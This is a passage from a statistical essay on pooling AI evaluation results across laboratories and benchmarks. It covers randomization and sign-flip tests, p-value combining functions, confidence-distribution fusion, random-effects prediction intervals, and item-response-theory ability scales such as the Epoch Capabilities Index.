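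The choice of questions biased the results in the other direction, against some of OpenAI's models. For a test of conflicting instructions, people had searched for prompts that broke specific OpenAI models, and OpenAI then ran the same prompts on the other models. Suppose X and Y each fail on a different random tenth of all possible prompts. If testers keep only the prompts that broke X, X fails all of them and Y fails about a tenth, although the two are equally robust. Randomly swapping the labels X and Y is therefore not a valid test of equal robustness for prompts collected this way.

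The scheming tests have the same flaw. OpenAI ran each model 100 times in each of 13 simulated situations, almost all of which it had developed against its own smaller reasoning models. It found almost no difference between the two companies' models. But the design probably put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, so they could be better than the other company's despite the similar results.

The published results do not support a randomization test. For the scheming tests, an analyst would need each model's rate in each situation, but OpenAI reports only averages and the number of situations in which the rate was below certain levels. With those rates, a sign-flip test could use $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ patterns, but the way the situations were selected would still undermine it.

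Anthropic's half had different weaknesses. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary, lists heavy reliance on Claude to score the answers and text-based scaffolds that may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. In one part, an AI investigator ran 50 open-ended investigations of each model. It chose its questions as it went along, so there are no matching items on which to swap labels.

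Anthropic could have used real randomization by setting up 100 investigations in advance and drawing lots to decide which 50 would examine X and which would examine Y. Shuffling those assignments would give an exact Fisher test, provided Anthropic published a score for every investigation. Any bias in the investigator or the scorer would still be attributed to the models.

### Joint tests by government institutes

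Government AI safety institutes have tried harder to standardize their setups. Their international network ran joint tests in November 2024, February 2025 and mid-2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third test in full. That test was mainly meant to study testing methods, and it had two parts.

For cybersecurity, the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran two openly available models, labelled E and F, on 40 tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 from the Intercode benchmark. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the same tools and a temperature (randomness setting) of 0.7. Each institute then changed one setting at a time.

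Rewording the prompt or removing a single tool made no significant difference. Raising the temperature lowered E's success rate but not F's. Seah and colleagues suggest that this was because F had two further settings that restricted it to more likely words, while E had neither. Using the same temperature therefore did not treat the two models quite equally. Laboratories testing at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.15 would have found different gaps between E and F.

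Even the model labels are unreliable. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, identifies model F as the one that got worse at higher temperatures. A reader who used the labels to combine this summary with another source would attribute the effect to the wrong model.

This design could support a good test for hidden versions. If two institutes each make ten baseline attempts at every task and their setups are the same, the 20 results for each task are exchangeable, and an analyst can shuffle the institutes' names among them in 184,756 ways. The analyst could do this for all 119 tasks to test whether the institutes' results differ by more than chance. If the institutes also drew lots to decide which of them made each attempt, this would be a Fisher test and not only a permutation test. The analyst would need each institute's results for every task, but the report mainly presents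 aggregate success rates and charts.

The other part of the exercise tested whether two more models, A and B, would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. Singapore's institute ran the main tests once per model, on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Other institutes translated the tasks and judged the answers in their own languages. On average, A behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and B in about 23%.

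Central testing removes most differences in setup, but the judges varied with the language. Seah and colleagues found that some annotators forced a pass or fail on unclear cases, while others more readily marked them as not applicable. A difference between French and Korean pass rates could therefore come from the annotators. Comparing A and B within one language is safer because the same institute judged both models, although strict annotators could still lower one model's pass rate more than the other's.

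With task-level scores, an analyst could run a sign-flip test comparing A with B. The nine languages use the same underlying tasks, so the analyst should flip the labels jointly across languages, as with laboratories that share items.

Judges can differ even within one language, so two laboratories with identical model settings but different judges can still measure different effects. The automatic judges in this exercise disagreed with the human ones on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), introducing a follow-up test on data leakage, also warn that differing opinions about a task can make evaluations inconsistent.

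### What laboratories need to record

To check whether two results concern the same treatment, a reader needs the following from each laboratory:

1. The model's dated snapshot and the date of the run.
2. The harness, the benchmark files and the supporting software, with version numbers.
3. The complete prompt, including hidden instructions and worked examples.
4. The scaffold, the tools and any limits on time or tokens.
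5. The reasoning setting and every sampling setting, including the number of answers per item and the rule for cutting answers off.
6. The serving provider, or the local software and numerical precision.
7. The grader and its instructions.
8. A code that identifies each item by its content, with each model's raw output and score on it.

*Every Eval Ever* has fields for most of this information, but laboratories rarely fill them in. The serving provider is missing or unknown in 98% of the entries. If each of the 31 formats counts equally, an average of 27% of entries name the provider and 23% give the temperature.

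The first seven records show whether the setups differed. The eighth shows whether that difference changed the gap between the models, but only if both laboratories ran both models. If one laboratory tested only X and the other only Y, the records can't separate the effect of the setup from the effect of the model. To separate them, each laboratory would have to run the other's model in its own setup, at least on a shared sample of questions.

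Suppose X's lead differs by one point between the laboratories on half of the items, with the differences going in both directions. Detecting an average difference of 4 percentage points with 80% probability would take about 2,450 items, far more than most agent benchmarks contain. Laboratories that want to pool such results would do better to agree on one setup before they start.

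## Two laboratories using different benchmarks

Laboratories that agree on a setup may still choose different benchmarks. Suppose one laboratory runs models X and Y on a coding benchmark and finds X ahead by 2 points, while another runs them on a mathematics benchmark and finds X ahead by 8 points. Each lead has a standard error of 0.5 points, which requires about 8,000 items per benchmark if the models' results differ on a fifth of them. The benchmarks share no items and each laboratory generates its own outputs, so the two results are independent.

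The two estimates conflict with the assumption of a common effect. If X's true lead were the same on both benchmarks, the estimates would be 6 points apart only about twice in $10^{17}$ attempts. An analyst can still put them into any combining function, despite this conflict.

### What the combining functions give

If both estimates are normally distributed, the 95% limits for the supposed common lead are:

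| Method | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stouffer | 4.31 | 5.69 |
| Double-exponential | 4.83 | 5.17 |
| Fisher, one function for each end | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| Edgington | 1.62 | 8.38 |

Stouffer's method adds z-scores. A lead of 5 points is six standard errors above the coding estimate and six below the mathematics estimate, so the z-scores cancel and 5 appears to fit both results perfectly. The interval's width depends only on the standard errors, so estimates of 4.9 and 5.1 would have given the same interval.

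The double-exponential method adds logarithms of tail probabilities. If the true lead were 5 on both benchmarks, each laboratory's result would be a one-in-a-billion error. The method's result depends almost entirely on the ratio of these probabilities, and hardly at all on how small they are. If the true lead were 4.83, the coding result would already be about 60 times as probable as the mathematics result, which is enough to reject 4.83. The interval is therefore only about a quarter as wide as Stouffer's, even though the two estimates contradict each other.

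Neither interval contains either laboratory's estimate. When the standard errors are equal, Stouffer's interval is still useful as the ordinary interval for the simple average of the two leads, which is well defined even if the leads differ. The double-exponential interval cannot be used this way, because if the true leads are 2 and 8, it contains their average in only about 36% of repetitions.

More data makes the problem worse. When the true leads are only 1 point apart, Stouffer's interval contains the true coding lead about 71% of the time. If both laboratories use four times as many items, their standard errors halve and this figure falls to about 19%.

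Held and colleagues found similar failures when they simulated studies whose effects varied around a mean. Without an adjustment for this variation, coverage of that mean could fall below 25% for the standard common-effect average and for most of the p-value methods they tested, including Fisher's. Coverage stayed above 75% for Edgington's method because its intervals widen when the studies disagree. In the example, its interval runs from just below the lower estimate to just above the higher one.

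### Why an empty interval is useful

With Fisher's method, the mathematics result rules out every lead below 6.67 and the coding result rules out every lead above 3.33, so no common lead remains. A high p-value from one result cannot offset a very low one from the other, because the method multiplies p-values and a p-value is never more than 1.

Held and colleagues list empty intervals among the problems of combining two-sided p-values. An empty interval is awkward to report, but it is also evidence that a premise is false. A valid 95% interval misses the true value at most 5% of the time, and an empty one always misses it, so empty intervals must be rare when the premises hold. Fisher's method gives an empty interval for about one in 6,000 pairs of equally precise studies of the same effect. An analyst who gets one should suspect that the leads differ, that a standard error is too small,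 or that somebody made a mistake.

In the example, however, this warning appears only when the estimates are more than 2.67 points apart and the interval becomes empty. The interval is narrowest just before that. Estimates of 3.7 and 6.3 would give an interval from 4.97 to 5.03, which looks very precise even though a direct test of the difference between the two estimates gives a p-value of 0.0002. The analyst should therefore run that test before combining anything.

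Using one function for both limits removes the warning. Testing for an increase would then give an interval from 6.67 to 8.39, and testing for a decrease would give one from 1.61 to 3.33. Each interval looks ordinary but depends almost entirely on one laboratory's results.

### Conclusions that don't need a common effect

The simplest response is to test only the global null, that X and Y are equally good on both benchmarks. The data are very strong evidence against it. In this example the analyst can also conclude that X leads on both benchmarks, because the larger of the two one-sided p-values, 0.00003, is a valid p-value for the hypothesis that X fails to lead on at least one of them.

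An analyst can also keep the two leads separate and combine them according to what a reader needs. Cunen and Hjort propose a general scheme for this called II-CC-FF, which has three steps:

1. **Independent inspection.** Each study gives a confidence distribution for its own parameter $\psi_j$.
2. **Confidence conversion.** The analyst converts each confidence distribution into a log-likelihood, which measures how well each value of $\psi_j$ fits that study's data.
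3. **Focused fusion.** The analyst adds the log-likelihoods and finds the best fit for each value of the quantity of interest, $\phi$, which can be any function of the $\psi_j$.

If $\phi$ is a weighted sum, $b_1\psi_1 + b_2\psi_2$, and the estimates are normal, the result is the same weighted sum of the estimates, with standard error

$$\sqrt{b_1^2 s_1^2 + b_2^2 s_2^2}.$$

Suppose a company expects 70% of its use to resemble the coding benchmark and 30% the mathematics benchmark. X's lead for that company is $0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 8 = 3.8$ points, with an interval from 3.05 to 4.55. Equal weights give Stouffer's interval again. X's leads on the two benchmarks differ by 6 points, with an interval from 4.61 to 7.39. This difference may be the most useful finding because it shows that the size of X's lead depends on the task.

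The scheme can also use studies that can't estimate the quantity of interest on their own. Cunen and Hjort combine 11 trials of drugs to reduce bleeding after childbirth. Six trials report average blood loss and its standard deviation. The other five report only how many women lost more than 500 millilitres. If blood loss is normally distributed, these counts give information about the drug's effect $\beta$ divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$, but not about $\beta$ itself. The first six trials estimate both $\beta$ and $\sigma$, so all 11 contribute to the final estimate, a reduction of 83.7 millilitres with an interval from 73.1 to 94.4.

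*Multivariate Meta-Analysis of Heterogeneous Studies Using Only Summary Statistics* (Liu, Liu and Xie, 2015) gives a method for combining studies when some of them can't estimate the parameter of interest. Analysts usually leave those studies out and lose the information in them. The method instead multiplies the confidence densities of all the studies, which are the slopes of their confidence distributions, and so uses both direct and indirect information about the parameter. It needs only summary statistics, yet in large samples it is as efficient as maximum likelihood on all the individual data.

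Both methods need a known relationship between the parameters. If two laboratories run the same graded benchmark and one publishes average scores but the other only the share of scores above a threshold, a statistical model of the scores could relate the two measures, as in the blood-loss trials. A lead on a coding benchmark and a lead on a mathematics benchmark have no such relationship unless the analyst assumes one.

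### Putting both leads on one scale

The leads may differ only because a point means something different on each benchmark. Suppose X leads Y by 94% to 92% on coding and by 58% to 50% on mathematics.

| Scale | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| X's lead in points | 2 | 8 |
| Reduction in errors compared with Y | 25% | 16% |
| Odds ratio | 1.36 | 1.38 |

X's advantage is four times as large on mathematics as on coding when measured in points, but larger on coding when measured in errors avoided. The odds ratios are nearly equal. An analyst who had chosen the odds ratio in advance could reasonably combine these results. But an analyst who chooses the scale after seeing where the laboratories' results agree loses the coverage guarantee, as does one who chooses the combining function that way.

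Another common approach divides each lead by the standard deviation of scores across many models. If the standard deviation is 5 points on coding and 20 on mathematics, both leads become 0.4 standard deviations. The result depends on which models the analyst includes, since adding a few very weak ones increases the standard deviation and shrinks the standardized lead.

Equal numbers on a shared scale also do not show that the benchmarks measure the same ability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is an inference about capability, and that this inference depends on a theory of what capability is. Averaging accuracy, for example, assumes every question is equally informative. Their example is MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark whose questions can require factual recall, language skills and several kinds of reasoning at once. They also point out that benchmark writers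 phrase each question only one way. If X handles one writer's style better than Y does, that advantage becomes part of X's lead, and changing the scale will not remove it.

### Discounting studies that disagree

Robust methods try to protect the combined result from studies that don't belong with the rest. Xie and colleagues developed such methods within their confidence-distribution framework. RDocumentation's *Meta-Analysis via a Unified Framework of Confidence Distribution* says the software limits the impact of unknown outlying studies.

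An earlier version by Singh and colleagues starts from one study the analyst trusts. It gives another study a weight of 1 if its confidence interval overlaps the trusted study's and 0 if it doesn't. A smoother version reduces the weight gradually as the two estimates move apart. As the samples grow, each interval shrinks around its study's true value, so studies whose true value differs from the trusted study's eventually drop out of the pooled result.

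With leads of 2 and 8, the result depends entirely on which laboratory the analyst trusts. The 95% intervals, 1.02 to 2.98 and 7.02 to 8.98, do not overlap. An analyst who starts from either the coding or the mathematics laboratory gets back that laboratory's own interval. With only two studies, there is no majority against which to identify an outlier.

The guarantee also applies only in large samples. If the true leads were 1.5 points apart, the overlap rule, using 95% intervals and Stouffer's method, would still include the second laboratory about 74% of the time. The final interval would contain the trusted laboratory's true lead only about 56% of the time.

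Robust methods make more sense when five or more laboratories have run the same benchmark and one has a broken harness. When the benchmarks differ, an outlying result may be correct. If X leads by about 2 points on four benchmarks and by 8 on a fifth, discounting the fifth would hide the task X is especially good at.

### Benchmarks as a random sample

A random-effects analysis treats the true leads as draws from a population of leads:

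$$\theta_j \sim N(\mu, \tau^2), \qquad \hat\theta_j \sim N(\theta_j, s_j^2).$$

The mean $\mu$ is X's average lead across all benchmarks in the population, and $\tau$ is the spread of its true lead between benchmarks. This allows for leads of 2 and 8, but it requires the benchmarks to be a random sample or at least exchangeable.

Laboratories choose benchmarks deliberately, which makes exchangeability hard to defend. If Y's developer chose the coding benchmark and X's developer chose the mathematics one, a reader would expect X to do better on mathematics before seeing any scores. Even a neutral laboratory may choose a benchmark because it is famous or because it still separates the best models. The population is then the benchmarks that laboratories like to report, which may have little to do with the work a reader wants done. Laboratories could make the benchmarks exchangeable by drawing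 them at random from a published list, and the results would then apply to that list.

Claggett, Xie and Tian (2012), in *Nonparametric Inference for Meta Analysis with Fixed, Unknown, Study-specific Parameters*, treat the effects as fixed numbers that may all differ, because they consider both a common effect and a random sample of effects difficult, if not impossible, to verify. The analyst then estimates a summary of the effects, such as the median or the smallest. In the example, the smallest lead is clearly the one on coding, with an interval from 1.02 to 2.98, so X leads by at least about 1 point on each benchmark.

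Estimating the smallest lead is harder when several leads are nearly equal. If both true leads were 5, the smaller of the two estimates would average about 4.7, because the analyst would always be choosing the estimate that came out lower by chance. Claggett and colleagues correct for this by repeatedly drawing a random value from each study's confidence distribution and averaging the draws that lie close to the smallest. They prove that this gives valid intervals in large samples whether or not some effects are equal.

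### The average lead and the lead on the next benchmark

A reader whose own task is neither of these benchmarks needs to know how X would do on another one. Noma and Schwarzer (2026), in *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation*, propose a way to answer this that repeats three steps thousands of times:

1. Draw a value of $\tau^2$ from its confidence distribution.
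2. Draw a value of $\mu$ from its confidence distribution, given that $\tau^2$.
3. Draw a new true effect from $N(\mu, \tau^2)$.

The middle 95% of the new effects form a prediction interval, and the middle 95% of the values of $\mu$ form a confidence interval for the average. Older methods use a single estimate of $\tau^2$, which makes their intervals too narrow when there are few studies.

For leads of 2 and 8 with standard errors of 0.5, the confidence distribution of the spread is simple. Cochran's $Q$, the usual measure of disagreement between studies, is $6^2/(2 \times 0.5^2) = 72$. If the spread were $\tau$, $Q$ would be distributed as $1 + 4\tau^2$ times a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom, so

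$$H(\tau^2) = P\!\left(\chi^2_1 > \frac{72}{1 + 4\tau^2}\right).$$

This reaches 0.025 at $\tau = 1.8$ and 0.975 at $\tau = 135$. The upper limit is impossible, since no lead can exceed 100 points. The table below gives results for this example and two larger sets of benchmarks, with the same standard errors.

| Leads observed | Spread $\tau$ | Average lead | Lead on the next benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
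| 2 and 8 | 1.8 to 135 | −33 to 43 | −61 to 71 |
| 2, 5 and 8 | 1.5 to 19 | −2.5 to 12.5 | −10 to 20 |
| Ten leads with mean 5 and standard deviation 3 | 2.0 to 5.5 | 2.9 to 7.1 | −2 to 12 |

With two benchmarks, the intervals are too wide to be useful, even though each laboratory is certain that X leads on its own benchmark. More items would not help. Even if both laboratories measured their leads perfectly, the interval for the average would still run from −33 to 43, because two leads give little information about how much leads vary between benchmarks. Cunen and Hjort also warn that large studies may not help when there are too few of them. The popular prediction interval that Higgins and colleagues proposed is undefined for two studies, because its multiplier comes from a t-distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of studies minus two, which here is zero.

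With ten benchmarks, the average lead is clearly positive, but X could still trail on the next one. Noma and Schwarzer find the same pattern in six trials of intravenous iron for patients with heart failure. On average, iron multiplies the risk of a bad outcome by 0.80, with an interval from 0.62 to 0.95. The prediction interval for the true effect in a new trial runs from 0.49 to 1.20, so iron might have no benefit or do some harm in that trial.

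In Noma and Schwarzer's simulations of 4 to 20 studies, the new prediction intervals had roughly the right coverage, or slightly too much. However, they do not claim the intervals are exact, and the method still assumes effects follow a normal distribution. The method also can't correct for a laboratory that chose its benchmarks to suit X.

### Do benchmarks of the same ability agree?

Pooling may cause fewer problems when both laboratories use benchmarks of the same ability, such as reasoning. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such labels are a good guide to what benchmarks measure. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 of safety concepts such as bias and refusal of harmful requests. They labelled each benchmark with the concept its creators meant to measure, ranked the models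 on each benchmark, and calculated the rank correlation for every pair of benchmarks. This correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

They first dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four where answer-format problems had distorted the rankings. Except for summarization, the capability benchmarks among the remaining 48 correlated well with others of the same label, but often just as well with those of different labels. For example, reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as closely as with each other.

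Safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated poorly. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations were close to zero or negative. Some safety benchmarks had more in common with capability benchmarks. For example, accuracy rankings on BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. Many BBQ questions can't be answered from the information given, so a model can fail by reasoning badly as well as by relying on a stereotype.

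In a second analysis, Desai and colleagues predicted whether a model would pass individual items, using either one ability shared by two benchmarks or a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Separate abilities improved the score by only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, compared with 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. The improvement was 0.062 for refusal benchmarks paired with over-refusal benchmarks, which penalize models for refusing harmless requests. Models that do well on one kind tend to do badly on the other, so averaging a model's leads on the two would hide this trade-off.

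Desai and colleagues sorted reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks into three formats: multiple choice, free answers that must match a reference, and free answers that another AI model judges. In a regression on format and concept, sharing a format predicted a higher correlation between benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept, such as reasoning (0.275 compared with 0.138). Two laboratories could therefore agree about X and Y partly because both used an AI judge.

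These findings undermine the argument that two laboratories must be estimating the same effect because both benchmarks are labeled as reasoning tests. They also weaken the case for treating all benchmarks with one label as exchangeable, particularly in safety. But they do not show that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability, because the models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters and large models tend to beat small ones at almost everything. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this general factor. They also caution that weak correlations between safety benchmarks may reflect the breadth of a concept such as bias rather than poor tests.

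Even a perfect rank correlation wouldn't justify assuming a common effect. If every gap between models were four times as large on mathematics as on coding, both benchmarks would rank all 53 models identically, but X's lead could be 2 points on coding and 8 on mathematics. Benchmarks with a high rank correlation can also order particular pairs of models differently. If scores on two benchmarks are jointly normal with a rank correlation of 0.8, the benchmarks order about 80% of randomly chosen pairs the same way. For two models of similar ability, the probability is closer to half.

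High correlations do not make the two laboratories' results dependent, because the correlations describe how true performance varies across models, not the chance errors in measuring X and Y.

For any particular X and Y, X's leads over Y are better evidence than the labels. Desai and colleagues published scores for all 53 models on all 56 benchmarks, so an analyst can calculate one model's lead over any other on each benchmark and see how much it varies.

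## Developer-reported scores placed on one scale

X's leads of 2 points in coding and 8 in mathematics look very different, but the analyst converted them to similar odds ratios, 1.36 and 1.38. Some researchers go further and put every model and benchmark on one scale. They give each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, so that they can estimate the same abilities from results on different benchmarks. This is the main alternative to combining p-value functions. However, many of the scores come from announcements by developers, who choose which results to report.

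### Ability, difficulty and slope

The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply it to whole benchmarks. They model the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

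Here $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope is shallower the more the benchmark's items vary in difficulty.

Epoch AI, the research organisation where three of the paper's five authors work, publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two of them, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes (0.08 and 0.21). A model with an ability of 145 should score 49% on WeirdML and 48% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ability of 150 should score 59% and 72%. The same difference in ability therefore produces a gap of 10 percentage points on WeirdML and 24 on ARC-AGI.

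For two models on one benchmark, the equation implies

$$\ln(\text{odds ratio}) = \alpha_b\,(C_X - C_Y).$$

Each benchmark's difficulty cancels out of the odds ratio. If the coding and mathematics benchmarks had the same slope, X's nearly equal odds ratios would mean nearly equal ability gaps. But the analyst can't estimate the slopes from the scores of X and Y alone, because doubling every slope and halving the ability gap would predict the same odds ratios. The analyst needs scores from other models to estimate how steep each benchmark is relative to the rest.

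### How overlapping results link the scale

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that share none. Suppose model X scores 73% and model Z scores 50% on benchmark A, while Z scores 73% and model Y scores 50% on benchmark B. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, X is one unit above Z and Z is one unit above Y, so X is two units above Y, although no benchmark tested both.

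An error in any score used to link two models affects the estimated gap between them. If the harness for benchmark B wrongly lowered Z's score to 63%, the estimated gap between X and Y would shrink from 2 units to 1.53, even though the scores of X and Y were correct. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their external scores generally come from different setups for different models, even on the same benchmark.

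They choose the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared prediction errors, with a small penalty on large values. They set the scale's arbitrary zero point and unit by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They leave out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. On this scale, the ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year.

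### How uncertain are the abilities?

Ho and colleagues set the error bars in the original paper by moving a model's ability away from its estimate until the fitting error rose by 5%. These bars are not confidence intervals. The analysis has 253 free parameters, so if the errors were independent and equally variable, a 5% rise would correspond to about seven standard errors with every other parameter held fixed. Dividing the bars by seven would not give a valid standard error, because the other parameters are uncertain too.

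The current index uses a Bayesian model instead. The observed score follows a distribution between 0 and 1 with mean $\mu$, the expected score, and standard deviation $2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. The model estimates a separate noise level $\sigma_b$ for each benchmark, which includes the effects of item choice, differences in setup and any failure of the curve to fit. The formula does not include the number of items, so the model treats a score from 30 questions the same as one from 12,000 unless the other scores show that the benchmark is noisy.

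Epoch AI reports the posterior mean of each model's ability with a 90% credible interval. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these two scores have no uncertainty and every other interval describes a position relative to them. The posteriors can serve as confidence distributions only if their intervals have the right coverage, which a Bayesian model does not guarantee.

A reader also can't get a margin of error for the gap between two models from their separate intervals. Epoch AI lists o1 at 142.7, with an interval from 140.9 to 143.7, and o3 at 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5. Both estimates depend on the same benchmark difficulties and slopes, so their errors may be correlated. To get an interval for the 4.4-point gap, the analyst has to calculate the gap in each draw from the joint posterior and find the interval from those values.

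### One number for ability

Giving each model a single ability number makes the common-effect assumption in different units. The gap between X and Y must be the same on every benchmark after adjusting for the slope, and the models must rank in the same order on every benchmark, apart from noise.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is not literally true. Claude models score higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Some Gemini models show the opposite pattern. An analysis of almost the same data found a second dimension of ability, which its author called "Claudiness", that combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. The single number still predicts scores fairly well, explaining on average 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores.

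That is good enough for tracking progress over several years, when abilities change a lot. It may not be good enough for comparing two leading models, which may differ less in overall ability than in particular subjects. Good prediction also doesn't show what the number measures. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* describes it as a tendency to get high scores across benchmarks and calls it a distorted reflection of general capability.

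### Ranking models from 5,371 reported scores

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, tried this approach on developers' self-reported scores. They collected 5,371 scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, covering only 10.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They fitted an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, much like Epoch AI's, and gave less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions.

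To test the rankings, they withheld whole families of related benchmarks, estimated the models' abilities from the remaining benchmarks, and compared the resulting ranking with the models' ranking on each withheld benchmark. They did this both with ten benchmarks from a well-known index and with all eligible benchmarks, using the same models each time. The table gives average rank correlations for 120 withheld benchmarks.

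| Method | Ten selected benchmarks | All eligible benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Average of standardized scores | 0.742 | 0.765 |
| A straight line for each benchmark | 0.764 | 0.815 |
| S-shaped curves, equal weights | 0.765 | 0.799 |
| S-shaped curves, less weight for similar benchmarks | 0.765 | 0.802 |

Using more benchmarks improved the predictions from S-shaped curves by about 0.035. The weighting made almost no difference to the predictions, and straight lines predicted at least as well as curves.

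Cleaner data also helped. When Lin and Lin removed 38 benchmarks with unresolved differences in versions or settings, the full set's correlation on the 66 withheld benchmarks they could still compare rose from 0.794 to 0.815. Its advantage over the selected set shrank from 0.051 to 0.024 and was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

### Near-duplicate benchmarks

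The weighting matters more when benchmarks repeat one another. Lin and Lin added four exact copies of a benchmark to the table and refitted the abilities, and they repeated this for eight benchmarks. The copies contained no new information, but with equal weights the 354 models moved by an average of 1.9 places in the ranking, and one moved by 73. A simple average of standardized scores was even less stable, and models moved by an average of 5.9 places.

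Their remedy gives each benchmark a weight of

$$u_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j k(d_{ij})}, \qquad k(d) = e^{-d^2/(2h^2)},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the descriptions of benchmarks $i$ and $j$, and $h$ sets how close they must be to count as similar. A benchmark with no close neighbours gets a weight of about 1. Five identical entries get about one fifth each, so together they count as one. This reduced the average movement to 0.6 places, although one model still moved by 44.

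The remedy can make the results worse when developers report scores on only some of the copies. If a model has a score on the original but none on the four copies, that benchmark gets only a fifth of its intended weight. When a quarter of the models with an original score also had scores on the copies, the average movement was 0.76 places with this weighting and 0.68 with equal weights. Lin and Lin reduced the movement to 0.15 by calculating the weights separately for each model from the benchmarks reported for it.

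A near-duplicate benchmark can still be useful if its scores come from a new measurement. In a simulation with eight abilities and a fixed weight for each, four independent new measurements of one ability reduced the mean squared error by 10%, while four exact copies left it unchanged. Similar descriptions show that benchmarks cover the same subject, but not whether their errors are independent.

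*Balance of Benchmarks* gives each ability as a point estimate with no margin of error, so it provides no confidence distributions to combine, even if its rankings predict other scores well.

### Models fitted to individual items

Both Epoch AI and Lin and Lin start from a benchmark's average score. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves then roughly doubles its weight, even though the answers are the same. An item-level model avoids this problem because it counts each answer once, whether or not the benchmark is split. In its simplest form, the log-odds that model $m$ answers item $i$ correctly are $C_m - d_i$, where the item difficulties $d_i$ are random draws from a population.

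*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses models of this type, called generalized linear mixed models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it as AI 800-3. It covers 22 language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite.

Keller and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed items, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy in the wider population of items. According to NIST's *New Report*, some pairs of AI models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Mixed models often gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but they require more assumptions about the items.

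Scores can be noisy for different reasons on different tasks. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with questions about tables of penguins and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. Performance varied more from question to question on the penguin task, while repeated answers to the same question varied more on the logic task. A laboratory that wants a more precise score should therefore put more of its effort into new questions on the penguin task and into repeated answers on the logic task.

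The main advantage of an item-level model for pooling is that a laboratory can use it to estimate an ability gap with a standard error that includes item noise. If the laboratory uses only its own answers, it can produce a confidence distribution that is independent of other laboratories' results.

### Combining confidence distributions on a fixed scale

Suppose one laboratory runs X and Y on 1,000 items with WeirdML's slope and difficulty, and another runs them on 1,000 items with those of ARC-AGI. An earlier analysis of other models has already fixed both slopes. Laboratory $j$ estimates the ability gap as

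$$\hat\delta_j = \frac{\ln(\text{odds ratio}_j)}{\alpha_j}.$$

If X beats Y by 59% to 49% in the first laboratory, the estimated gap is 5.0 with a standard error of 1.13. If X wins by 72% to 48% in the second, the gap is 4.9 with a standard error of 0.45. These standard errors treat the two models' scores as independent, which usually makes them too large when both models answer the same items. Combining the two confidence distributions as was done for the three Copilot experiments gives a pooled gap of 4.9, with a 95% interval from 4.1 to 5.7.

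Pooling works because the laboratories estimate the same gap from separate data. It depends on the single-ability assumption, so a reader should first test whether the estimated gaps differ, as with any common effect. The result is also approximate, because the log odds ratio is close to normal only when there are many right answers and many wrong ones.

Slopes that are held fixed can still be wrong. If ARC-AGI's slope has a standard error of 10%, the second laboratory's true standard error is about 0.66 instead of 0.45. Laboratories that use the same wrong slope also share its error, which pooling can't remove. The analyst can allow for uncertainty in the slopes by repeating the whole calculation with many plausible sets of them.

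Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* comes closest to this in practice. It takes difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates the models' abilities from mathematics or software benchmarks alone. It computes intervals by repeating the calculation with different draws of the difficulties and slopes and with each model's scores resampled. For example, a model might have a general ability of 155 and a mathematics ability of 160.

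But those two numbers should not be pooled as independent results, because the general index already includes the mathematics scores and pooling would count them twice. The mathematics and software abilities come from different scores, but they are not fully independent either, because they share slopes and difficulties that were estimated for the general index partly from those same scores.

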